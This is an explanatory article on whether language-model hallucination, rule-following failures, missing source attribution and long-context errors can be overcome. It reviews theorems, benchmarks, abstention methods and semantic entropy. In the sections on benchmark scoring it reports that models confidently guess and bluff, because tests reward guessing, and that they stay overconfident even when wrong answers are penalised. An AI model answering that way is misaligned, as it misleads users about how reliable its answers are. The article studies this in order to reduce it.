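# Whether hallucination, weak symbolic reasoning and missing source attribution in language models will be overcome

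## Language models and the four weaknesses in question

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The models have four well-known weaknesses. They confidently state falsehoods, an error researchers call hallucination. They apply explicit rules unreliably, they often cannot show where a claim comes from, and they lose accuracy on very long inputs. Researchers disagree about whether these weaknesses will go away, and a fair part of the disagreement arises because they mean different things by "language model" and "go away".

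### How a language model produces text

The small pieces are tokens: words or parts of words. The model takes in the tokens so far and computes a probability for each token that could follow. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the calculation again. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps (the bar means "given"):

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

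No term in this product stands for truth. A correct date of birth and a wrong one are both continuations with a probability attached.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that generating text one word at a time explains little about why models make errors, since people also speak one word at a time and any probability distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-word probabilities. They attribute errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language at all. Tokens do cause some errors, though. A model reads text in chunks and never sees the letters inside them, so it can get spelling questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, and it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Other assistants from spring 2025 gave answers as high as 7.

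A model learns the probabilities during training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numerical strengths of the connections inside the network) so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that came next in the text. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the Kalai paper, stresses that the training text is not labelled true or false.

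A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone, without looking anything up. This knowledge is uneven in a fairly predictable way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later article in *Nature*, that models rarely err on country capitals or Einstein's birthday, which the training text repeats many times. Models are less reliable on facts that appear only once, such as a date in somebody's obituary, and the article proves a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate for such facts.

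Pretraining produces a program that continues documents. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result.

Much recent progress comes from models that write a chain of thought, intermediate text that precedes the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended this line by line, arguing that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model considered pencil, coffee bean and candle in turn, then chose the bean.

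A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The question, any attached documents, the earlier conversation and the model's own chain of thought must all fit in it.

### The model and the system around it

All of this describes a model alone, but hardly anyone uses one that way. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Two common additions to a model are retrieval and tools. Retrieval fetches documents and places them in the context window before the model answers. Tools are programs, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, that the model can call by writing a command.

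An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it plans, calls tools, takes in the results and continues with little human help. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and tracks the task's progress.

The difference between a model and a system that adds tools to it matters for every claim about what "AI" can or cannot do. A model that cannot count the Ds in DEEPSEEK may have the same weights as a system that counts them correctly by running one line of Python. The tools also introduce new errors. A search can return the wrong page, and the model may then repeat its contents.

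### The four weaknesses

A hallucination is a plausible, confident statement that is false or that the given source does not support. These are different faults. In an example of the first, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The other fault is unfaithfulness to a supplied text. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model's summary says the regulator rejected it. A reader can spot this error by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about vaccines. An answer can also be factually correct but unfaithful to the text. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model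 that correctly answers that Google was founded in 1998 when the supplied document says 2001.

Researchers call these errors of factuality and of faithfulness. Many prefer the words "extrinsic" and "intrinsic", which different authors define differently. Kalai and colleagues call a statement extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or reality, while others do so only if the supplied text neither supports nor refutes it. The definition determines what a benchmark measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out about the existing tests.

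Missing source attribution also covers two problems. The first is citation support, which is whether a cited source backs the claim. If a model writes "Einstein was born on 14 March 1879" and links to an encyclopedia, a reader can open the page and check. The link doesn't show where the model learned the date, since thousands of pages in the training text may contain it and the linked page may not be among them. The second problem is training-data attribution, which is finding the training documents that an output resembles, or that caused it. Outsiders can seldom attempt this on a leading commercial model, because developers disclose little about what they trained on.

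A model alone has no document to cite, so it produces references the way it produces any other text. Invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Infrequent mention in the training text does not seem to explain them. Kalai and colleagues observe in the *Nature* article that authors publicise their work, so most publications should appear in that text several times. They suspect that the network represents such facts poorly, and remark that a plain database of titles would be more reliable.

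Symbolic reasoning means applying explicit rules to symbols so that the result depends on their form and not on familiar wording. A model may state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly judged that the word did not rhyme. Across seven models and 32 concepts, the models defined the concept correctly 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed to produce a valid example 40% of the time. All seven models are now old, so these rates don't describe current models, but newer models still need to be tested for the gap between stating a rule and applying it.

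A newer experiment takes recall out of the picture by handing the model the whole procedure. Start with S₁ = 6 and S₂ = 2. Then:

- S₃ = S₁ + S₂ = 8
- S₄ = S₃ − S₂ = 6
- S₅ = S₄ ÷ S₂ = 3
- S₆ = S₅ × S₃ = 24
- S₇ = S₆ − S₄ = 18

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on step-by-step procedures that a patient twelve-year-old could carry out. Average accuracy fell from 63% at five steps to 20% at 95. The reference answers came from an ordinary program that executes each step. The fifteen models include some very large open ones, but also several small ones that lower the average, and none of the closed flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the 20% figure does not represent the state of the art.

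The remaining weakness is in handling long inputs, which a model may accept without using correctly. Given a 300-page contract that sets a price on page 3 and changes it on page 212, a model may take in the whole file and still answer with the old price. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that even in windows of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the usable part is far smaller than the nominal size, partly because models get too little training on the far positions. Every window is also finite, so an input that keeps growing will eventually overflow it, and the surrounding system then has to cut the text, summarise it or search it.

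### Three standards of "overcome"

Mohsin and colleagues offer a proof that no language model can meet the most demanding standard, which is to make no errors on any input. They number all models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all inputs s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the "correct" answer to each input sᵢ as something other than what model hᵢ outputs, so every model on the list is wrong at least once.

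The trick works, but it also works against any other family of computer programs. Because it sets the correct answers to make the models fail, it does not show how often a model errs on questions that people ask. The paper adds that some questions which no algorithm can settle in general are ordinary, such as whether a loop in a program will ever stop. A model could respond to a hard case by saying that it cannot tell. The issue is then whether that counts as a failure, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood but is useless.

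A more practical standard is that a system should make fewer errors than a competent professional on a given task. Applying this standard requires specifying the task, the professional and the available resources. On evidence up to late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI systems can beat physicians' diagnostic accuracy in specific simulated settings while lacking the consistency that real clinics require. A system can therefore meet the standard on one task and fail it on a closely related one.

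The third standard tolerates errors as long as something flags or catches them. The model can flag possible errors by abstaining or by giving a confidence that matches how often it is right (calibration). A person can catch errors by opening the cited page, and software can catch them too. A proof checker, for example, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. A model can improve a great deal by this standard without becoming more accurate. On one set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that an older model got 24% right and 75% wrong, while a newer one got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest.

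### One birthday, several verdicts

Suppose someone asks a language model for the birthday of a retired land surveyor whom few people have written about. How to judge the answer depends on the standard used, whether the model can search, and whether the date is anywhere on the web.

| Standard | Model alone | With search, date published once | With search, date never published |
|---|---|---|---|
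| No errors on any input | Fails, unless "I don't know" counts as acceptable | Can get this question right, which settles nothing about the next one | Fails, unless "I don't know" counts as acceptable |
| Fewer errors than a professional | Loses to a librarian with a web browser | Can match the librarian | A draw at best, since the librarian finds nothing either |
| Errors flagged or caught | Passes if it abstains | Passes if it links the page and a reader can check it | Passes if it reports that it found nothing |

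A model that guesses a surveyor's unlisted birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over a thousand such surveyors, a model that always guesses gets about three birthdays right and 997 wrong, while a model that always abstains gets none right or wrong. A test that counts only correct answers therefore gives the guessing model the higher score. Search does not remove the problem, because even a good search engine cannot find an unlisted birthday. It can also introduce errors, since the page it finds may be about a different man with the same name, though a link to the page at least gives the reader a chance to notice.

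### The dispute

Some researchers think the weaknesses follow from the models' architecture or from statistics. Mohsin and colleagues call them intrinsic barriers and expect failures to grow as models become more capable. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) argues that models state correct principles but don't reliably apply them because they lack the mechanisms for principled reasoning. Zhang concludes that better prompting will not help.

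Others see these weaknesses as engineering problems that are already receding. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as an unintended result of training objectives and scoring rules, not an inherent deficiency, and note that its rates have fallen substantially since the early models. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The company sells these models, which is a reason to check its numbers, but that doesn't affect whether its argument is valid.

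The two camps disagree less about hallucination than they appear to. The impossibility theorems concern a model that makes no errors on any input, whereas OpenAI describes a model that declines questions it can't answer reliably, and OpenAI concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%. The camps disagree more directly about whether models can apply rules. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. This is hard to reconcile with a general inability to apply rules, though it would be consistent with a model that applies them well in some settings and badly in others.

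## Why training leads models to state falsehoods

Some hallucinations repeat falsehoods from the training text, and cleaner text would prevent those. But Kalai and colleagues prove in their *Nature* article that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, and even if the text includes many people admitting that they don't know something.

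The proof covers only pretraining. Later training stages cut the errors considerably but don't remove them. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what PGGB stands for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT said "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek said "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Such errors persist partly because most tests reward guessing.

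Other researchers have published theorems that seem to show that such errors are permanent. Each theorem still allows some way to avoid them, but these ways have drawbacks.

### Writing and classifying

Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks for a model: writing a text and labeling a given text as valid or erroneous. They prove that a calibrated model that labels texts badly must also write errors.

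A finite set of plausible texts is divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E, which number |V| and |E|. The training text comes from a distribution p that contains no errors. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.

In the quiz, the examiner tosses a fair coin. On heads he shows a text drawn from p, which is valid. On tails he shows an error picked at random from E, each being equally likely. To get an answer out of the model, look up the probability it gives to the text and answer "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|. Call the share of wrong answers err_iiv, where "iiv" is short for "is it valid". Then:

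err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in a weak sense. It is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately.

- **Accepting an error.** The examiner shows any particular error with probability 1/(2|E|). If the model accepts it, then the model also writes it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as often. So accepted errors make up at least twice as large a share of the model's writing as of the quiz.
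- **Rejecting a valid text.** A valid text comes up in the quiz with half its probability under p. Twice the rate of these mistakes is therefore the share of training text below the threshold. The model has to put about the same share of its own output below the threshold, give or take δ. Valid texts can't fill that share, since there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

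Adding the two gives the bound.

Suppose the retired land surveyor's birthday is absent from the training text. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date in the quiz and is wrong whenever the coin lands heads, which is half the time. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

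A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, because that answer counts as valid. The theorem still holds in this case. Text from the training distribution would give a date where the model writes "I don't know", so δ equals 1 and the bound drops below zero. A model can therefore avoid errors by abstaining, but if it abstains more often than its training text does, it is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense.

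Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, raising all their probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the slope of the training loss with respect to this factor, so it should be close to zero when training settles. A small δ doesn't require knowledge, since even a useless model that gives every text the same probability has δ = 0.

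Post-training has no such constraint. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-behaved assistant to be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should decline questions that ordinary text would answer. It can still be well calibrated in the everyday sense that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The bound is also weak when a question has many right answers and few wrong ones, because |V|/|E| is then large. It is stronger for questions about dates, names and numbers, where most possible answers are wrong.

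### Facts that appear once

A model can learn to spell because spelling has patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary, so each one must have appeared in its training data. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the general bound into one that depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, which a developer could count.

They assume that each question has a single correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others. Training consists of N examples, each pairing a question with its correct answer or with "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that get an answer exactly once in training, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then produces a model with

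err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how often a model will face a question that the text doesn't answer. The method is due to Alan Turing. If a collector nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species that he has caught only once, the chance that his next butterfly is of a new species is roughly 20%. A model may have memorised every birthday that appears once in its training text and still err at about the estimated rate, because the errors concern people whose birthdays don't appear there.

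Suppose 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear once, and N is 100 million. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates.

- The singleton rate is 0.20.
- The term for lucky guesses is 2/364, or about 0.005.
- The sampling term is (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000, or about 0.015.
- For a perfectly calibrated model, δ is 0.

The error rate is then at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this bound. With the same numbers, their upper bound is 20.1%, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on birthdays is between 18% and 20.1%. Their summary, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucinations, leaves out the correction terms.

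The corrections are large when N is small. With 10,000 examples, the sampling term alone is about 0.90 and the bound is roughly −0.71, which gives no information because every error rate is above it. With the same singleton rate, the bound turns positive at around 330,000 examples and is still only about 7.7% at one million. N counts birthday examples rather than tokens, so a corpus of trillions of tokens could still contain too few examples of some narrow class of facts for the theorem to give an informative bound.

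The bound is also uninformative about country capitals, for a different reason. The training text repeats them so often that sr is about zero and the right-hand side is negative. Tests show that models get capitals right, but the bound doesn't prove it.

For invented references, which the singleton rate doesn't explain, Kalai and colleagues suspect a poor model, meaning one that cannot represent the facts well or has fitted them badly. Their clearest example is the trigram model, a kind of language model dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two words before it. Give it these two openings:

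- She lost it and was completely out of …
- He lost it and was completely out of …

The correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it must treat the two openings alike, and if these two endings are the only choices, it is wrong at least half the time. Unlimited training text wouldn't help. Giving up calibration wouldn't either, because this version of the bound has no δ. A better model would help, and modern networks complete this sentence correctly, which is some reason to think that errors of this type can become less common as models improve. How much of the problem with references comes from such errors is still conjecture.

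*Hallucination, monofacts, and miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2026) provides some experimental support for the singleton bound. Kalai and colleagues cite it and judge that it largely corroborates the relationship between hallucinations, singletons and calibration. The experiment uses 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, date of birth, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. The training text is a random sample drawn with replacement, so some biographies appear several times and others never. The models are n-gram models, the family that includes the trigram model. A biography they produce counts as a hallucination if it isn't one of the 10,000, so hallucinations can be counted exactly. This set-up is very different from that of commercial models, whose developers publish neither the training text nor its singleton rate.

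### Statements beyond the training text

The singleton bound extends a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated language models must hallucinate* (2024). In that paper's setting, the model only produces statements, with no questions to answer and no option to abstain. A calibrated model's hallucination rate is then at least about the missing mass, which is the probability that the next statement from the source of the training text isn't already in that text.

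Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to keep a model from hallucinating. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. The training statements are all assumed to be true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. Das and Srivastava also prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates hallucinates.

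Their proof makes two assumptions. First, of the |U| statements missing from the training text, at most K are true, where K is far smaller than |U|. Second, the training text gives no clue which of these statements are true, so each is equally likely to be. Any unseen statement the model produces therefore has at most a K/|U| chance of being true, and is almost certainly false. If at most a million of a trillion unseen statements are true, another theorem in the paper implies that, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false.

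That figure is clearly wrong for ChatGPT because the second assumption doesn't hold. "347 + 589 = 936" may well be missing from the training text, but a model that has learned addition can still produce it correctly. Real knowledge is full of patterns that make some unseen statements far more likely than others. Das and Srivastava allow for such patterns to a limited extent, but this weakens their bound. Their theorem is best read as applying to facts like phone numbers and birthdays, where the ones in the text don't help to predict the next.

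For facts of that sort, a model can fully avoid hallucination only by making no new statements, which means repeating what it has read or answering "I don't know". Giving up calibration doesn't help if the model still guesses. Search helps by adding to the text the system can repeat, but Das and Srivastava note that a system with search can still go beyond both its training text and the documents it finds. They also point out that feedback on which outputs are true might reduce hallucination in a model that continues to make new statements.

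Their experiments are modest. They repeated the biography test and found that innovation and hallucination rates were exactly equal, as they concede one might have expected. They then trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and four language models judge whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed closely tracked the share that were new. A garbled sentence fails this test whether or not it is false, so the result is weak evidence about factual errors.

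In other theoretical work, facts can follow a pattern, so a program can produce new true statements. Gold proved in 1967 that a program that sees only valid examples from an unknown language, with no feedback on its errors, cannot in general identify the language. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) showed that such a program can still reach a point after which everything new it produces is valid.

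A program that avoids all errors may have to leave out many valid outputs. Suppose the hidden rule is "multiples of some number" and the examples so far are 12, 24 and 60. The number could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. A cautious program outputs only multiples of 12, such as 36 and 120, because they are valid under all six rules. It never errs, but if the hidden number is 4, it leaves out most of the valid outputs. A program that also outputs 8 is right if the number is 1, 2 or 4 and wrong otherwise. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) call this a trade-off between hallucination and mode collapse, which means producing only a narrow part of what is valid. A system that abstains whenever it is unsure also leaves out valid answers.

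### Limited memory

The errors discussed so far mostly concern facts missing from the training text. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, find a source of error that remains even when the training text contains every fact. They assume a closed world, in which anything missing from the training text counts as false, so the model only has to store a list of facts and reject everything else.

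A list of valid numbers takes up memory. If 10,000 of the ten trillion possible 13-digit numbers are valid, storing them exactly takes about 31 bits each. A program with less memory can store a short fingerprint of each valid number, computed from its digits, and accept any number whose fingerprint matches one of these. It will accept every valid number, along with some invalid ones whose fingerprints match by coincidence. Computer scientists call such a program a filter.

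Guo and Li prove that a language model with limited memory faces the same constraint. They have the model give each statement a confidence between 0 and 1, and score it by log-loss, a standard training measure that punishes confident mistakes heavily. When facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements, the best possible model does the following:

- It gives every fact the same high confidence.
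- It gives most false statements a confidence of zero.
- It gives the remaining false statements, a share q, exactly the same confidence as the facts.

Storing facts so that only a fraction q of invalid numbers look valid takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. With 10 bits per fact, q is 1/1,024, so nearly ten billion invalid 13-digit numbers would look valid. Each extra bit halves that number.

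Guo and Li's theorem shows that when memory is limited, the best model under log-loss gives some false statements at least as much confidence as the facts, rather than forgetting some facts or hedging with middling confidence. A common remedy for false statements is to have the model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold, but here any threshold that lets the facts through also lets these false statements through. A system can accept fewer false statements if it also rejects some true ones, but it can't improve on both without more memory.

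Giving up calibration therefore doesn't help, and a model that abstains withholds some true answers. Looking facts up works because the model can use outside documents instead of its memory. Further training on those facts can also help by increasing the share of the model's capacity used to store them.

Guo and Li tested the prediction on small networks trained on 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, the networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones. The overall confidence patterns used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same losses. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with two billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 10,000 made-up identification numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). Over twelve runs, the excess over the minimum was between 14% and 22%. Pretraining made the model learn faster but didn't noticeably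 improve the final trade-off.

These are good tests of the theorem, but they don't show that memory limits a leading model's recall of facts such as birthdays, since such models have vastly more parameters. Guo and Li reply that the memory available for a given type of fact can be much smaller than the parameter count suggests, because language and reasoning compete for the same capacity and matter more to the training objective. In the Qwen runs, the model stored at most 0.27 bits per trained parameter, against about 2 bits in the small networks. That supports the distinction between nominal and usable memory, though fine-tuning only a small add-on to the model probably exaggerates the gap.

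### The computability argument

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the broadest claim, that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. Like Mohsin and colleagues, they list all models and then define the correct answers so that each model is wrong somewhere.

1. A trained language model is a computable function that always finishes and gives an output.
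2. Each input has exactly one correct output, given by a ground-truth function f.
3. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f on at least one input.
4. The model learns about f only from examples of inputs with their correct outputs.
5. The function f can be any computable function.
6. For every model there is then some f on which it hallucinates.
7. This formal world is part of the real world, so real models must hallucinate too.

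The step to line 6 is valid, and Xu and colleagues strengthen it. If the correct answer to input number i differs from the output of every model up to number i on the list, each model is wrong on every input from its own number onwards, and so makes infinitely many errors.

Line 7 is much harder to accept, since nothing suggests that the actual facts about birthdays or drug doses are arranged to make the models fail. The argument shows only that each model would fail in some possible world. Xu and colleagues do give more natural examples, such as listing every string of 40 letters that uses only a and b. There are over a trillion such strings, and the number doubles with each extra letter, so any model with a practical limit on its running time will fail at some length. This limit is real, but it has little to do with why a model makes up a birthday.

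The argument does not depend on calibration. The paper gives two exceptions to this result. The first is a model that never answers, since it cannot hallucinate. The second is a system with a search engine, a database or a calculator. Such a system gets information about f from something other than training examples, so line 4 fails and the theorem no longer applies.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving each time, then a model that fails on every question after number 20 fails on infinitely many questions, but users see a failure only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any ground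 truth and any distribution of questions, enough correct training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small.

Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program they call a rote memorizer, which stores every question it is given with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. Most questions are short, so with enough examples the program will have stored nearly everything that users ask. The amount of data required is unrealistic, however, because there are more than 10¹⁴³ strings of up to 100 characters made of letters and spaces. They offer the program only as a tool for the proof, and they show that without further assumptions about language, no other method could succeed with much less data in the worst case.

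So the reply succeeds against Xu and colleagues, but it isn't reassuring about actual models. If a model hallucinates often, the cause lies in its data or its algorithm. This is compatible with the singleton bound, which applies to the finite text that developers have. With unlimited training text, there would eventually be no missing mass.

*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines whether abstaining gets around the computability problem entirely. It covers programs that must always finish and can answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". The question is how much such a program can safely answer.

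In a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, some statements can be proved, some can be refuted, and the rest are undecided. No program can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, whatever it answers for the undecided ones. The statements such a program answered "yes" to would form a computable set containing every provable statement and no refutable one, and a classical theorem shows that no such set exists. A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that do have a proof or a refutation.

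Imamura presents this as a consequence of known mathematics and stresses that it is a worst-case result, which doesn't show how often deployed models err. It also doesn't apply to some theories. For example, arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a procedure that settles every statement. Xu and colleagues still rightly list this arithmetic as prone to hallucination, because the procedure can take impossibly long on long statements. The result also requires infinitely many questions, so it doesn't apply to the birthdays of everyone alive, which would fit in a finite table.

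## Whether models can learn to say they do not know

Abstaining avoids the errors that most of these theorems predict, but it only helps if the model declines the questions it would get wrong. This requires an internal signal that distinguishes what the model knows from what it doesn't, and training that rewards the model for acting on that signal. Experiments have found imperfect signals of this kind, but training has mostly rewarded models for guessing instead of abstaining.

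### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models count only right answers, which favours guessing, as in the example of the surveyors' birthdays. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores none. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, guessing is the better policy whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

Now deduct L points for each wrong answer. On average a guess then earns

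p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with L = 9 it is 90%. The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should decline to decide.

No single penalty suits every use, because making up what an acronym stands for does little harm, while making up an elevator's load limit could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it, as students do in an exam.

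They also examined ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may favour bluffing, because on its ten-point scale an answer that doesn't help the user earns 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

Scores like these influence which models developers release, but they can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and the newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0%, but o4-mini also got 76.8% wrong, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. When the prompt said that wrong answers would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini guessed too and came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2%, so its lower score had come from declining questions.

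### Telling a model the stakes

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four leading models of the time, to see whether stating the penalty would change which methods look worthwhile. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those from a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
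3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. If not, it abstains.

Each cell in the table shows the score without the check, followed by the score with it. A score of 1 would mean every answer was right.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, model told to guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
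| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy score, so a developer judged on accuracy alone would leave it out. But it removed far more wrong answers than right ones. Gemini 3 Pro's share of wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, while its accuracy fell by ten points. GPT-5's share fell from about 44% to 14%, while its accuracy fell by seven points.

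The check helped all four models when the prompt stated the scoring. In the middle column, errors are free and abstaining makes no sense, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The check's advantage comes more from the penalty than from stating it. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 that the prompt hadn't mentioned, the check still raised all four scores. Stating the rule lets a model guess when guessing is free and hold back when it isn't. Claude Opus 4.5 had evidently been holding back, since its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt told it to guess.

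At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, which means they were badly overconfident.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found even less response to penalties. They gave eleven frontier models school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions, and stated penalties of up to 100 for wrong answers. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of their answers wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 25, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −1.6 per question, while abstaining on every question would score zero.

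The two experiments differ in their models, questions and prompts, so it is hard to say why one set of models responded and the other didn't. I suspect the type of question matters, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Few users state a penalty when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model also needs a sensible default for when none is stated.

### Signals of not knowing

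A model can't abstain on the right questions unless something tells them apart. One signal is disagreement among its own answers. The consistency check uses two answers, and a more thorough method from 2024, semantic entropy, uses more. Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen and two colleagues described it in *Nature*. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness.
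2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. The program computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of group i.
4. If the entropy is high, the system treats the answer as unreliable.

If ten answers all name Paris, the entropy is 0. If seven name one city, two name another and one names a third, it is about 0.80. For the retired land surveyor's birthday, ten answers might give ten different dates, and the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30.

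The method catches arbitrary guesses, which vary from one attempt to the next. It misses an error that the model repeats every time, because ten identical wrong answers also have an entropy of 0. Guo and Li's theorem gives a reason to expect some errors of this kind, since their memory-limited model assigns some falsehoods the same confidence as facts. Sampling many answers also multiplies the computation needed for each question.

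Other researchers look for the signal inside the network. In March 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, in which a group of internal features led the model to say by default that it couldn't answer. When a question named someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features switched that default off. These features didn't activate for an invented name, so the model declined. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model invented facts about the unknown person. The same error can occur without intervention when a name is familiar but the model has little else stored about the person.

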